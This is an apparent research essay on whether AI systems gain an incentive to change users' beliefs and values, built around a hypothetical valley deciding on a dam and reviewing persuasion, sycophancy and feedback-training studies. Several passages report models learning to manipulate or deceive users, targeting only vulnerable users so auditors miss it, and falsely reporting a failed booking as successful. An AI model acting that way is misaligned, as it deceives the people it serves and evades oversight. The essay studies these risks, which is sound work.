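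Telling the model to use only accurate information greatly weakened its ability to spread the theories, and a corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. A similar instruction would make it harder for the AI in the valley to spread falsehoods about the river, provided somebody could tell which claims about the spirits were accurate.

### AI against professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the largest comparison of AI with skilled human persuaders, covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people in four experiments. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a position on a British policy issue from 0 to 100, exchanged messages with a human or an AI that argued for it, and then rated their agreement again. Control participants chatted with an AI about something non-political. In the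 first experiment, the persuasive conversations lasted a median of 14 minutes.

The AI systems moved people about 13 points further than the control conversation did. No group of humans came close, even with cash prizes of up to £1,000 for the best of them:

| Human persuaders | Number | Points moved, compared with control | AI's lead in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
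| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Debaters who returned after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked to an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% for the different groups of humans.

The AI's advantage seems to come from how much information it can produce. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. It also made fewer checkable claims per conversation, about 12 instead of about 37.

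The claims did not have to be true to persuade people. Across the experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. People were also bad at noticing falsehoods. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated with people's sense that the persuader had lied.

In the fourth experiment, the AI competed with 18 canvassers to raise money for Save the Children. Each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with a control conversation, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pence, so the AI also influenced what people did with real money, though the amounts were small.

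Most of this influence faded. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants from the first three experiments five to ten months later, 2,782 replied. Among them, the AI's effect had shrunk from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had shrunk from 7.3 to 0.4, which was not statistically detectable. The effect on donations was also undetectable after about four and a half months.

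It's not clear why belief in conspiracy theories stayed lower for two months while opinions on policy mostly returned to where they had been. It may be because the follow-up on policy came later, or because a conspiracy theory usually rests on factual claims that somebody can refute for good, whereas people keep hearing new arguments about tax. In the valley, if the forty's 20% loss of confidence faded in the same proportion as the opinions on policy, a loss of only about 3% would remain after some months, and the barrier would again score higher than the dam.

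However, a single conversation is a poor model of an assistant that people consult every day. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that real-world effects may depend on how often people talk to AI. Nobody has yet run this kind of experiment over several years.

Other experiments give weaker evidence for the same conclusion. Chatbots moved voters' ratings of candidates by ten points on average before the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian magazine. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports that a chatbot could make people's moral judgements of particular scenarios stricter or more lenient, and that the effect was larger two weeks later. Participants didn't notice that the chatbot was trying to persuade them. But the study had only 53 participants, and an effect that grows with time is unusual enough to need a larger study.

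### Religious and supernatural beliefs

No published trial appears to have tested whether conversations with an AI change people's religious beliefs. *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. The researchers asked participants who reported no conspiracy theory to give another belief that most experts would reject, and GPT-4o argued against it for two rounds. Confidence fell by 5 points among the 449 people with such beliefs, compared with 10 points among 506 believers in conspiracy theories. The paper does not report results for supernatural beliefs separately.

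The experiment probably left out many of the beliefs that matter most here. GPT-4o also checked whether each belief conflicted with expert consensus, and the researchers excluded 221 people because it judged that their beliefs did not. A belief in spirits that leave no trace might well be excluded this way, since experts have nothing to examine. Such a belief could also be hard to argue against, because the AI in all these experiments seems to persuade mainly by supplying facts, and there are few facts about a being that makes no observable difference. The forty might be easier to persuade if they think the spirits bring good harvests, because the AI could then show them harvest records.

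People may also listen to an AI less readily on religion. Boissin and colleagues told some participants they were talking to an expert and others they were talking to an AI, which made no significant difference to how far their beliefs fell. But Medical Xpress (2023) describes an experiment in which 274 American Christians read a sermon online. Those who thought an AI had written it found it less credible, because they felt an AI was less able to think or feel like a human. An AI might therefore have trouble introducing a new rite under its own name, though it could still supply a priest with arguments for one.

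Automation might weaken religion even when the machines never argue about it. *Exposure to Automation Explains Religious Declines* uses data on more than three million people and finds that religion has declined more where people have had more exposure to robots and AI. The link holds across countries, metropolitan regions and individuals. This is a correlation, and places with many robots also differ from other places in many other ways. If automation does cause the decline, the decline is a side effect, because a factory robot's measured performance does not improve when people nearby become less religious.

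Language models also tend to be more sceptical about religion than the people who use them. *Whom to Trust About the Unseen* (2026) compared people's and models' confidence ratings for a set of religious and scientific beliefs. People's ratings averaged 5.39 for the religious beliefs and 5.93 for the scientific ones. The models' averages ranged from 2.10 to 3.38 for the religious beliefs and from 5.48 to 6.07 for the scientific ones. If users gradually adopt the views that models express, many of them could drift towards disbelief even though no model gains anything from it. This is a guess, because the study didn't measure the models' effect on users.

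### Whether training rewards influence

Researchers first looked for this incentive in small simulations. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, studied learning algorithms that can do better by changing their own future inputs, such as which users they have or what those users like. Whether an algorithm did this depended on its training. An algorithm that looked harmless could start doing so once the researchers added an outer layer of training that tuned it according to its later performance. Carroll and co-authors later simulated a recommender system in more detail and tested a penalty for shifting users' preferences.

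Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) provide the most direct evidence about language models in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They used reinforcement learning to train models to get positive feedback from simulated users, in settings such as therapy-like conversations, booking help and political questions. The models reliably learned to manipulate or deceive users when this earned better feedback, although nobody had told them to.

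The models could also learn to recognise vulnerable users and manipulate only them, behaving properly with everyone else, even when just 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable. Further safety training and filtering helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. An auditor who talked to the AI as an ordinary user would probably see nothing wrong. In the valley, such an AI might concentrate on the few believers who were easiest to persuade, and converting only seven is enough to make the other 33 lose their compromise.

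This experiment shows that training on feedback can produce manipulative strategies that nobody asked for. It doesn't measure how well those strategies would work on real people, because the researchers specified in advance how the simulated users would react. Some of the strategies also didn't involve changing anyone's values, such as telling a user that a failed booking had succeeded.

A real system developed a related fault on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model *sycophantic*, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI said the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal,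 which had been limiting sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because its evaluations and trials with users looked good.

The episode is good evidence that a reward from users can change how a widely used system treats their beliefs. It is weak evidence for conversion, since OpenAI did not report whether anyone's beliefs had changed. Such a reward also gives a sycophantic model no incentive to make people's beliefs more alike, because each person's approval depends only on agreement with that person. The model would tell the forty that the river has spirits and the sixty that it has none, which would, if anything, harden the disagreement.

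Recent experiments have not supported the strongest claims about how recommender systems change beliefs. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (2023), Guess, Malhotra and colleagues replaced the algorithmic feeds of consenting Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. Over three months around the 2020 American election, these users spent much less time on the platforms, but their political attitudes and polarization did not change significantly.

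A defender of the original warning could reply that the algorithm had years to change these users, and that three months without it might not undo the change. There is also some evidence that feeds can affect political attitudes. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that moved hostile political posts up or down in people's feeds on X for ten days. Their feelings towards the opposing party changed by about two points on a 100-point scale.

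So the order of posts can influence people a little. But in both experiments, the researchers changed the feed. Neither experiment tested the mechanism Russell warned about, in which a platform's algorithm comes to favour certain content because of how that content later changes users.

### Whether people become more alike

A persuasive AI makes people more alike only if it pushes them towards the same position. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, every persuader argued for the same position on each issue, and the AI's lead over human persuaders was larger among people who had initially agreed less with it: 8.7 points at the 25th percentile of initial agreement, against 3.7 points at the 75th. Part of this difference may be because people who already agreed had less room to move. A single AI that argued for one side with everybody could therefore narrow the range of opinion. Rival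 campaigns with their own AIs might leave the range unchanged or widen it. Hackenburg and colleagues note that the companies that build the most persuasive models could decide which positions those models argue for.

There is better evidence that AI makes people's writing more alike. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2025), 118 people from India and the United States wrote about topics connected with their cultures, such as food and festivals, some with suggestions from an AI and some without. The suggestions moved the Indian participants' writing towards Western styles and changed both what they wrote about their own culture and how they phrased it.

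Somebody who accepts a Western phrase for a Hindu festival keeps the same beliefs, but an AI that learned people's values from such texts would underestimate how much those values differ. Over time, people might also come to think of the festival in the terms they used for it, though the experiment didn't test this.

Switching between AI models may not restore much variety if the models resemble one another. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang et al., 2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many reasonable answers, such as creative writing prompts. It found that a model tends to repeat itself when asked the same thing again, and that models from different companies often give strikingly similar answers. This is evidence about what models write, not about whether people adopt the ideas. Even so, a million people who ask a model for help with a wedding speech may end up with less varied speeches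 than if they had asked their friends.

An AI system can also leave out disagreements that people still have. *The Value of Disagreement in AI Design, Evaluation, and Alignment* (Fazelpour and Fleisher, 2025) uses the term *perspectival homogenization* for cases where some part of a system's design, evaluation or alignment excludes relevant disagreement or reduces its influence without good reason. One of its examples is the labelling of training data. If several people label a post as hateful or harmless and the developers keep only the majority's answer, the data omits the minority's judgement, even when the minority knows most about the subject. Models trained on such data have wrongly labelled posts in African American English as toxic.

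Suppose the developers of the valley's AI asked all hundred people whether a dam would harm anyone in the river, and recorded only the majority's answer, which was no. The record would leave out the forty people who answered yes, so the AI would lose their disagreement before it had any incentive to remove it. Their values would be easy to combine with the others', because the AI would have no sign that they differed. A check for whether the AI had converted anyone would find nothing, because no one's beliefs would have changed.

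Fazelpour and Fleisher distinguish this loss of disagreement from the uniformity that results when many organisations use the same or similar models. For example, two content filters could each ignore a different minority and so make different mistakes. The researchers propose checking every stage of development, not only the finished system, for places where disagreement gets lost.

The Habermas Machine, an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, aims at agreement and has had some success. Tessler, Bakker and colleagues built it for *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024). The members of a small group write down their opinions on a political or social question. A language model drafts several group statements, and a second model predicts how each member would rank them. The system applies a voting rule to these predicted rankings to choose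 a statement. The members then criticise it, and the system revises it.

The study's 5,734 participants tended to prefer the machine's statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided after the discussion. The best statements reflected the majority view but also took account of dissent.

Of all the evidence here, this comes closest to the valley, because the system combines many people's views, which then converge. But the questions concerned what a society should do, and there is no sign that anyone changed their mind about what kinds of things exist. The convergence may also be a by-product, since the system searches for a statement that suits the opinions people have already written down and doesn't score better if they agree more later. It may still have a slight incentive to persuade, as in RLHF, because people judge each statement after reading it.

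### Telling an incentive from a side effect

There is no evidence so far that any AI system has changed people's ontology because this made their values easier to combine. Studies of persuasion show that AI systems can change beliefs, but not that they have this incentive to do so. Studies of user feedback show an incentive, but it applies to each user separately. The Habermas Machine combines people's views and brings them closer together, but it has no clear incentive to bring them closer. Finding these features separately doesn't show that any one system would have them all.

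An experiment would have to separate belief change that raises the AI's score from belief change that is only a side effect. Carroll and colleagues' definition of an influence incentive covers both. Researchers could train copies of the same model to manage a shared resource, let them talk freely to the people who depend on it, and change one feature at a time.

The most informative change would be to stop disagreement from lowering the AI's score. Suppose one copy manages a single river for the whole valley, while another manages two rivers, one for each group. The second copy can dam one river for the sixty, leave the other alone for the forty, and score 100 without changing anyone's mind. If the copy with one river weakened people's belief in spirits much more than the copy with two, the likely reason would be that disagreement lowered its score. If both weakened it equally, the shift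 in belief would more likely be a side effect of ordinary conversation with a sceptical model.

The researchers could also change which belief leads to the highest score. If a dam could satisfy unbelievers at most 80%, a valley without believers would score 80, while a valley of believers would still score 100. An AI that acted to maximize its score would then have reason to spread belief in the spirits, even if its own world model contained no spirits.

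| Change to the experiment | Expected result if belief change is a side effect | Expected result if the score drives it |
|---|---|---|
| Each group gets its own river | About as much change as before | Much less change |
| Belief in spirits becomes the most rewarding belief | Change in the same direction as before | Change towards belief in spirits |
| The score uses people's original values | About as much change as before | Much less change |

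The training would need a time horizon long enough for changing people's beliefs to increase the model's reward. The researchers would also need to test the model before this training to see how much it already changes people's beliefs.

Choosing the participants would be hard. Simulated people cost little, but their reactions depend on the researchers' assumptions, as in the study by Williams and colleagues. Trying to weaken real people's religion would be unethical. As a compromise, volunteers could play a game in which they acquire a belief about some unseen creature and then try to protect the creature. The researchers could explain everything afterwards, and the conspiracy experiments suggest that a corrective conversation can undo a newly acquired belief. But a belief acquired an hour ago is probably much easier to change than one somebody grew up with, so even a clear result would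 not show whether the same AI could convert the forty.

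## Telling correction from conversion

A rule against changing anyone's world model would also stop an AI from teaching. If one of the forty believers asks whether a dam would kill the fish, and remembers the answer, the AI has lastingly changed his world model. Strictly speaking, that is a conversion, though almost everyone would want to allow it. Fewer people would allow a three-year campaign to make the forty stop believing in the spirits, or one to make the sixty believe in them. A workable rule has to distinguish the answer from the campaigns, and both believers and unbelievers have to be able to accept it.

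### When a value loses its object

The same change of belief can leave a person with different values, depending on how she reacts to it. In a follow-up to *The Pointers Problem*, Abram Demski imagines people who try to keep their ancestors' ghosts happy, and who explain honesty, diligence and not murdering relatives in terms of those ghosts. Demski gives three ways such a person might react to learning that there are no ghosts. She might drop the explanation and go on thinking that lying is wrong. She might drop every value she had explained by ghosts and keep only the others, such as physical pleasure, beauty and dancing. Or she might try to work out which values she would have held anyway and which ones the belief had warped.

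Someone who stops believing in the river spirits may also go on valuing them and miss them, as people can miss a friend who turned out to be an impostor. Suppose the forty react like this, and each stays 0.3 less satisfied than their neighbours whatever happens to the river. The dam then scores 60 + 40 × 0.7 = 88, so the AI still scores higher by converting them. It could gain another 12 points a year by talking them out of their grief.

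The AI would also have a reason to discourage them from transferring their concern to the river itself, since they would then still oppose the dam. Even someone certain that spirits don't exist could object to an AI influencing people's reactions in this way.

Demski thinks the problem is manageable if the person's beliefs already determine how she would react, because the AI can learn what her reaction would be. The hard case is a person who doesn't trust her own first reaction and wants help thinking it through. In the valley, the most available helper is an AI with a stake in the answer. The sixty would be in the same position if they came to believe in the spirits. They would have to decide how much the spirits matter compared with irrigation, and the AI would gain if they decided that the spirits mattered more.

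### Whether the new belief is true

Many of the proposed tests for acceptable influence come up in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* (2026), an essay by the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes, and in the replies to it. The table applies five tests to the answer about fish and to the two campaigns, assuming that the answer is accurate and both campaigns use only true statements.

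| Test | Answer about fish | Campaign against the spirits | Campaign for the spirits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the new belief true? | Passes | Passes if there are no spirits | Passes if there are spirits |
| Did the person agree beforehand? | Passes | Fails unless they asked for it | Fails unless they asked for it |
| Does the person approve afterwards? | Passes | Passes if it works | Passes if it works |
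| Is the persuasion honest and open? | Passes | Depends on what the AI discloses | Depends on what the AI discloses |
| Would the AI say the same if its score didn't depend on the belief? | Passes | Fails | Fails |

*Constructive Alignment* includes a version of the truth test. This version allows a policy only if the expected error in the beliefs that shape a person's preferences never increases. The paper applies the test to factual errors, not moral disagreements, and advises caution where reliable evidence is limited.

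Whether the river has spirits is a factual question on which reliable evidence is limited. If the AI measures error by its own model, and that model has no spirits, each person who stops believing reduces the measured error and each new believer adds to it. A believer's model would give the opposite result. The AI could instead count only errors about things that anybody can check. But then neither belief nor disbelief in spirits that leave no trace would count as an error, so the test would permit conversion in either direction.

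If the spirits are supposed to leave traces, an AI can mislead people about them without saying anything false. Suppose the elders have predicted twenty harvests from the spirits' moods and got ten right, and that each success ought to double a villager's odds that the spirits exist and each failure halve them. Together, the twenty results leave the odds unchanged. An AI that mentions only the failures lowers the odds by a factor of about a thousand, and one that mentions only the successes raises them by the same factor. A listener who knew how the AI had chosen its facts would discount them heavily, which is one reason to ask whether the AI is open about its choice of facts as well as whether they are true.

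### Consent beforehand

One reply to Byrnes argues that influence counts as guidance or therapy if people consent to it. Another answers that many people who consented to coaching or therapy later felt manipulated, because consent is only a prediction that the change will turn out well. A believer who asks the AI for the strongest case against the spirits has consented to hearing it, as has an unbeliever who asks for the strongest case for them. But neither has consented to the combined effect of small remarks the AI might make over two years of conversations about other things.

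The AI also can't wait for consent to everything it tells people. It can safely presume that a driver would want to know that a bridge is out, even without being asked, but it can't presume that someone would want to hear an unrequested argument for or against a religion.

In a group, the consent of the people who change their minds doesn't cover the others whom the change affects. If seven of the forty ask for the case against the spirits and find it convincing, the AI builds the dam, and the other 33 lose their compromise without having agreed to anything. Yet giving the 33 a veto over what their neighbours may read and believe would be intolerable. Consent can make each of the seven conversations acceptable, but the AI still has an incentive to look for seven people who might ask.

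### Approval afterwards

*Constructive Alignment* also requires a policy to have "reflective endorsement", which means that the person, judging by their final preferences, isn't too dissatisfied with how things went. This has the same weakness as the final-reward objective, because a successful campaign for or against the spirits would leave nobody objecting. Byrnes notes that a brainwashed person would by definition be very happy to have been brainwashed, so the approval has to come beforehand.

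Used alone, this test favors changing people thoroughly, because a complete campaign would pass, while one that stopped halfway might leave the forty confused and resentful and so fail. *Constructive Alignment* combines the test with limits on how far a system may shift people, and in a case like this the limits alone would have to prevent the complete campaign.

The political theorist Jon Elster described a similar fault in *Sour Grapes* (1983). In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. Elster calls preferences *adaptive* when a person comes to want only what she can get, through a process she isn't aware of. He objected that utilitarianism would count the fox as losing nothing by going without the grapes. The forty might be in the fox's position if the AI built the dam over their objections and they changed their minds after ten years.

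However, if the forty expected the spirits to take revenge and nothing happened for ten years, they may have learned something. Elster's account suggests a way to tell learning from resignation, because adaptive preferences tend to reverse when the options change, whereas lessons from experience tend to last. If the forty would take up the belief again once the dam had gone, they had probably only resigned themselves to the dam. The check is imperfect, since after ten years there may be nobody left to teach the belief.

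One reply to Byrnes describes a possible fix from the alignment research group ARC Theory. The AI would act only if a person's future selves broadly liked the action, including the selves that would have existed if the AI had acted differently. Suppose the AI can build the barrier and leave beliefs alone, campaign against the spirits, or campaign for them. Only the campaign against the spirits would turn the forty into people who approve of that campaign. If the selves from each plan count equally, a third of their future selves would approve, so the AI would drop the campaign.

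The result depends on which plans are on the list. If the AI could think of four more ways to make the forty disbelieve, five of the seven plans would produce selves who approved. As acknowledged in the reply, the proposal needs a reasonable way to weight possible actions and combine the verdicts.

### The manner of persuasion

Another approach is to look at how the change came about. Nora Ammann, in her writing on the "value change problem" (2023), argues that some changes in people's values are legitimate and others aren't, and that much depends on whether the person can take an active part in the change. Somebody who sets out to appreciate a new kind of music directs the process herself, unlike somebody whose feed slowly alters what she enjoys. Ammann also treats the loss of legitimate change as a risk, so freezing people's values wouldn't satisfy her.

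Replying to Byrnes, Demski offers a way to make the idea of legitimacy more exact, using a principle from the philosopher Bas van Fraassen. Roughly, if you trust the process by which your opinion will change, then learning what you will later think is a reason to think it now. In symbols,

P(*X* | I will later give *X* probability *r*) = *r*.

The principle fails when you expect to be drunk, to forget or to be deceived. Many people refuse heroin even though they know they would want more after trying it, because they don't regard that later wish as better informed. Demski calls a process legitimate for a person if it satisfies the principle. He presents this as a convenient definition and expects a full account of legitimacy to be as complicated as human values.

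Applying this test to the valley means asking the forty which processes they trust. A believer might accept a survey of the river but reject three years of conversation with an AI that scores higher if she stops believing. That seems right. But if her religion teaches that all doubt is temptation, she may trust no process that could end in disbelief. Likewise, an unbeliever who regards every religious experience as a delusion may trust no process that could end in belief. The test would then protect both of them from correction as well as manipulation.

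Rules about how an AI may persuade people also permit a lot of influence. In the persuasion experiments, AI systems changed people's minds mainly by giving them information, which is the method such rules recommend.

### Why the AI chose the message

The last test in the table is whether the AI chose what to say because of the effect on its own score. The test treats believers and unbelievers alike, and nobody has to decide whether spirits exist to apply it. It also distinguishes between two AIs that send the same message about harvests, one because a villager asked and the other because disbelief raises its score. Nobody could tell them apart from a single transcript. Investigators would have to know what the training rewarded, or see how the messages changed when the reward changed.

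Byrnes considers a broader version, in which the AI supplies relevant information but has no opinion about what people end up wanting. He thinks this fits our intuitions well but rejects it because explaining things well requires caring what people end up believing. A good teacher notices where a pupil is confused and chooses words to correct the pupil's beliefs, which are entangled with the pupil's desires. Byrnes wants advanced AI to explain unfamiliar truths about AI risk to us in this way, and he doubts that an indifferent AI could do it.

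The argument is a reason not to make an AI indifferent to people's beliefs, but it doesn't justify rewarding the AI when those beliefs are convenient. A teacher who wants pupils to understand floods chooses words to help them understand, not to affect whether the dam gets built. One commenter suggests that an AI could aim for people to understand the evidence fully without trying to influence what they conclude from it. In the valley, it would keep explaining until the forty could describe the flood records and the arguments on both sides, then stop, even if they still believed in the spirits.

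Another commenter proposes checking whether the outcome depends on the listener. A manipulator who wants everyone to support the dam adjusts the arguments so that everyone ends up supporting it. If the adviser is honest, you have to know the listener to predict what they will conclude. Agreement among different listeners could be a useful warning sign on contested questions, but it works badly on settled ones, since every good arithmetic teacher also brings a varied class to the same answers.

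Byrnes's ideal explainer is a "disagreeable nerd" who wants us to understand things properly, but a third commenter points out that a missionary or a conspiracy theorist may want the same thing just as sincerely. An AI that teaches from conviction could not tell by introspection which of them it resembled. This is a reason to keep the aim of helping people understand separate from the aim of getting them to agree, whichever side the AI thinks is right about the spirits.

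### Whether manipulation has a definition

Byrnes doubts that any definition of manipulation is precise enough to constrain a very capable AI. In his account, people ordinarily trace an action back to somebody's free will and stop there, as though the will had no earlier causes. If Bob gets someone to press a button by lying about what it does, we say that the press was really Bob's doing. But hunger, upbringing and conversation all affect what people want. An AI that could predict people well would treat its own remarks as another of these causes, with no obvious boundary between advising somebody and steering them. Byrnes adds that people tend to call influence "counsel" when they like it and "manipulation" when they don't.

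Several replies dispute that the idea depends on this picture of free will. One of them describes deception in purely causal terms, as one party saying misleading things that lead another to form false beliefs and act on them in ways that serve the first party's preferences. This description fits Bob's case well, but it is harder to apply to a campaign that uses only true statements and leaves people with no belief that anyone can show to be false.

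As a stopgap, Max Harms has proposed penalising an AI for any change in a person's values, compared with what they would be if the AI did nothing. He concedes that this would discourage even a conversation about the history of philosophy. Byrnes thought the problem was worse, since plain facts also change what people want. Harms replied that his proposal concerns what people value for its own sake, not their plans. The AI could tell him that a shop was closed, which would change his plan to go there, but it should not change how much he cares about pigs by telling him intense stories about their suffering. Byrnes then added a note that he might have overstated his objection, though he still has no idea how to train the kind of AI he studies to draw this distinction.

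Belief in spirits is hard to class with either the shop or the pigs. If the forty value the spirits' welfare for its own sake, then opposing the dam is only a plan for protecting it. News that there are no spirits would be like news that the shop is closed, and Harms's rule would permit the whole campaign. But if losing the belief also makes them stop caring about spirits, the campaign is like the stories about pigs. Whether the rule permits the campaign therefore depends on how each person reacts to losing the belief, and the AI may be influencing that reaction too.

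Other commenters accept that the boundary is blurred but think human judgement can handle it. One suggests telling an instruction-following AI to avoid anything its user would consider manipulative and to report borderline cases. The objection in the thread is that the AI might steer the user away from asking awkward questions.

Courts manage with terms such as "undue influence" that have no exact definition, so Byrnes's argument doesn't make rules against manipulation useless. But it does suggest that they will fail first in unclear cases, where a system with a strong incentive to manipulate people has the most room to do so. Defendants also rarely spend years changing what the public means by "undue". Byrnes worries that an AI that respects social norms but also wants some outcome could do something similar, gradually shifting the norms towards that outcome and regarding this as helpful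 advice. He limits his argument to a hypothetical brain-like AI and declines to comment on language models.

### What current rules would catch

Slow drift is the hardest case for rules applied to one conversation at a time. Suppose the forty begin certain that a dam would harm the spirits, and each weekly conversation with the AI lowers their confidence by 0.2 percentage points. If their satisfaction changes in proportion, the dam overtakes the barrier in week 84, when their confidence is still about 83%. No single conversation would look unusual, and if people's ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, a trial of one conversation would need roughly 250,000 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

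OpenAI calls its Model Spec a formal framework for how its models should behave (*Inside our approach to the Model Spec*, 2026). OpenAI's earlier summary, *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, says that models should help users make their own best decisions and should avoid steering them with an agenda. The October 2025 version (*Model Spec*, 2025) adds a commitment not to let anyone use the models to undermine human autonomy or for "targeted or scaled" manipulation.

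The ban on steering with an agenda fits the valley's AI well, if "agenda" includes whatever its training happened to reward. Still, someone checking its replies one by one would find nothing to object to. The word "scaled" covers influence on a whole population, but the commitment is about what people use a model for, and nobody in the valley has set out to manipulate anyone.

Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, asks Claude to change people's beliefs only by legitimate means, such as evidence and sound argument. It treats influence that Claude would be uncomfortable disclosing as a warning sign. It also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. This is close to the worry about making people more alike. But the disclosure test works only if the model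 can detect its own influence. Training could make a model slightly discourage talk about spirits without giving it any plan to disclose.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The prohibition applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A separate prohibition covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a particular social or economic situation, and the Act's preamble gives religious minorities as an example of people in such a situation.

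The preamble also says that harm may build up over time and that the provider need not have intended it. The European Commission's guidelines of February 2025 distinguish manipulation from lawful persuasion, which is open about its aims and lets people judge for themselves. The guidelines also say that a system can learn manipulative techniques in training even if no one intended it to.

The Act could in principle cover a slow drift, but a case against the valley's AI would face two obstacles. If every message were accurate and relevant, a court might find that the AI had persuaded people without using a manipulative technique. The court would also have to identify a significant harm. A believer may think that losing touch with the spirits is among the worst things that can happen to a person, while an unbeliever may see it as a relief. The 33 people who lose their compromise have a more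 tangible complaint, and the Act does count harm to people other than those the system influenced. But they would first have to show that a prohibited technique had influenced their seven neighbours.

A rule meant to catch drift would measure people over months instead of judging each message separately. *Constructive Alignment* proposes two such limits. Both compare a person's expected preferences at each time with what they would be under some baseline policy. One caps the difference at every step, and the other caps the sum of the differences over the whole period. The paper describes the first as a limit on the speed of change, but as written it limits the distance from the baseline at any time, so it also applies to slow changes. With a cap of 10 points of confidence, the drift in the valley would reach the limit in week 50, well before the dam became the AI's best option.

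These limits don't distinguish correction from conversion, since an accurate answer about fish counts against the allowance just as a campaign does. They also depend on the choice of baseline. The paper says that minimal intervention may be the right baseline in some cases, while in education it may be a human tutor. It concedes that a baseline of no intervention suits people badly if their existing preferences come from addiction or discrimination. For the forty, the baseline might be a village with no AI, one with a priest or one with a sceptical schoolteacher, and each would give a different measure of how far the AI had moved them.

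## Judging the AI by values it has not touched

Rules and limits of this kind restrain the AI, but it would still gain by changing people. Designers could instead score the AI only by values it had no part in shaping, so changing people would not raise its score.

### The values people started with

The simplest approach is to judge every outcome by the values people held when the AI arrived. Under this *initial-reward objective*, the AI maximises the expected sum of R(*x*ₜ; θ₀) over all steps *t*, where θ₀ is a person's cognitive state at the start.

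In the valley, even after a conversion, each year with the dam would still score 60, against 66 for the barrier. Over ten years, the barrier scores 660, while one year of converting and nine years of the dam score 590. Conversion scores 16 points less than the barrier in the first year and 6 less in each later year, so a longer horizon makes it look worse.

One drawback is that this can lock in the values a person starts with. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* gives the example of Charlie, whose therapy chatbot learns his preferences once and then trains to satisfy them over long conversations. If Charlie starts out endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot will probably encourage them, even if he would have come to question them later. Similarly, if Bob is a conspiracy theorist when the AI arrives, the best policy by his initial values is to keep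 showing him conspiracy theories, and to draw him back in if he recovers.

Suppose the forty stop believing in the spirits for reasons unrelated to the AI. By everyone's present values, the dam would now score 100 and the barrier 70, but the AI keeps the barrier. It may even have a reason to revive the old belief if the forty would otherwise replace the barrier with a dam.

Designers could measure people's values again every few years. The paper warns that this may not undo lock-in, since a person whose values the AI has kept from changing may just repeat the old preference. In the valley, it would also bring back the incentive to convert people. If the designers update the standard at the end of the fifth year, an AI that plans beyond that year can convert the forty during it and gain from this every year afterward. More frequent updates reduce lock-in but let the AI benefit from conversion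 sooner.

An AI judged by a fixed standard may still change people's values. The paper adapts a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. He does nothing about it on his own, but his AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he dislikes the life and rates each further step of it at −10. An AI that judges everything by his original ambition will make him a poet and keep him one. It would do the same if he rated the life at −1,000, because his later opinion doesn't count.

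A community could end up like Derek. Suppose the forty want a road to their shrine more than anything else, so that pilgrims can come to honour the spirits. The AI builds one. The road also brings traders, newspapers and other religions, and after twenty years most of the forty have stopped believing and resent paying for repairs. If their original values concerned the pilgrims and not their own faith, the AI's score stays high throughout.

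Designers could choose another fixed standard, such as the values people would hold if someone corrected their beliefs, but this wouldn't rule out cases like Derek's.

### The values people would have had

People's values also change when no AI is involved, so the standard could change with them. The *natural-shifts objective* maximises the expected value of

Σₜ Σ_θ P(θₜ = θ | inaction) × R(*x*ₜ; θ).

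The AI scores each step by every cognitive state the person might have reached by then if the AI had done nothing, and weights each state by its probability.

Suppose that without the AI, one of the forty believers would stop believing in the spirits each year. After seven years, the standard would include only 33 believers, few enough for the AI to build the dam. Arguing against the spirits would not let the AI build it sooner, because the standard depends only on what people would have believed without the AI.

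However, the AI is now judged by the values people would have had in a history that never took place. Suppose the AI had helped the elders record their stories, and this kept the belief alive, so that all forty people still hold it after seven years. The AI would build the dam anyway. All forty would object, but the AI would count seven of them as delighted.

The objective also gives an AI no credit for helping people towards better values than they would have reached alone, which is much of what we want from a teacher or a therapist. The values people would have without the AI can also be bad. If the forty would have followed a preacher who taught them to hate their neighbours, the AI would have to serve that hatred. Derek is no better off, because he would keep his ambition if the AI did nothing, so the AI still pushes him into poetry.

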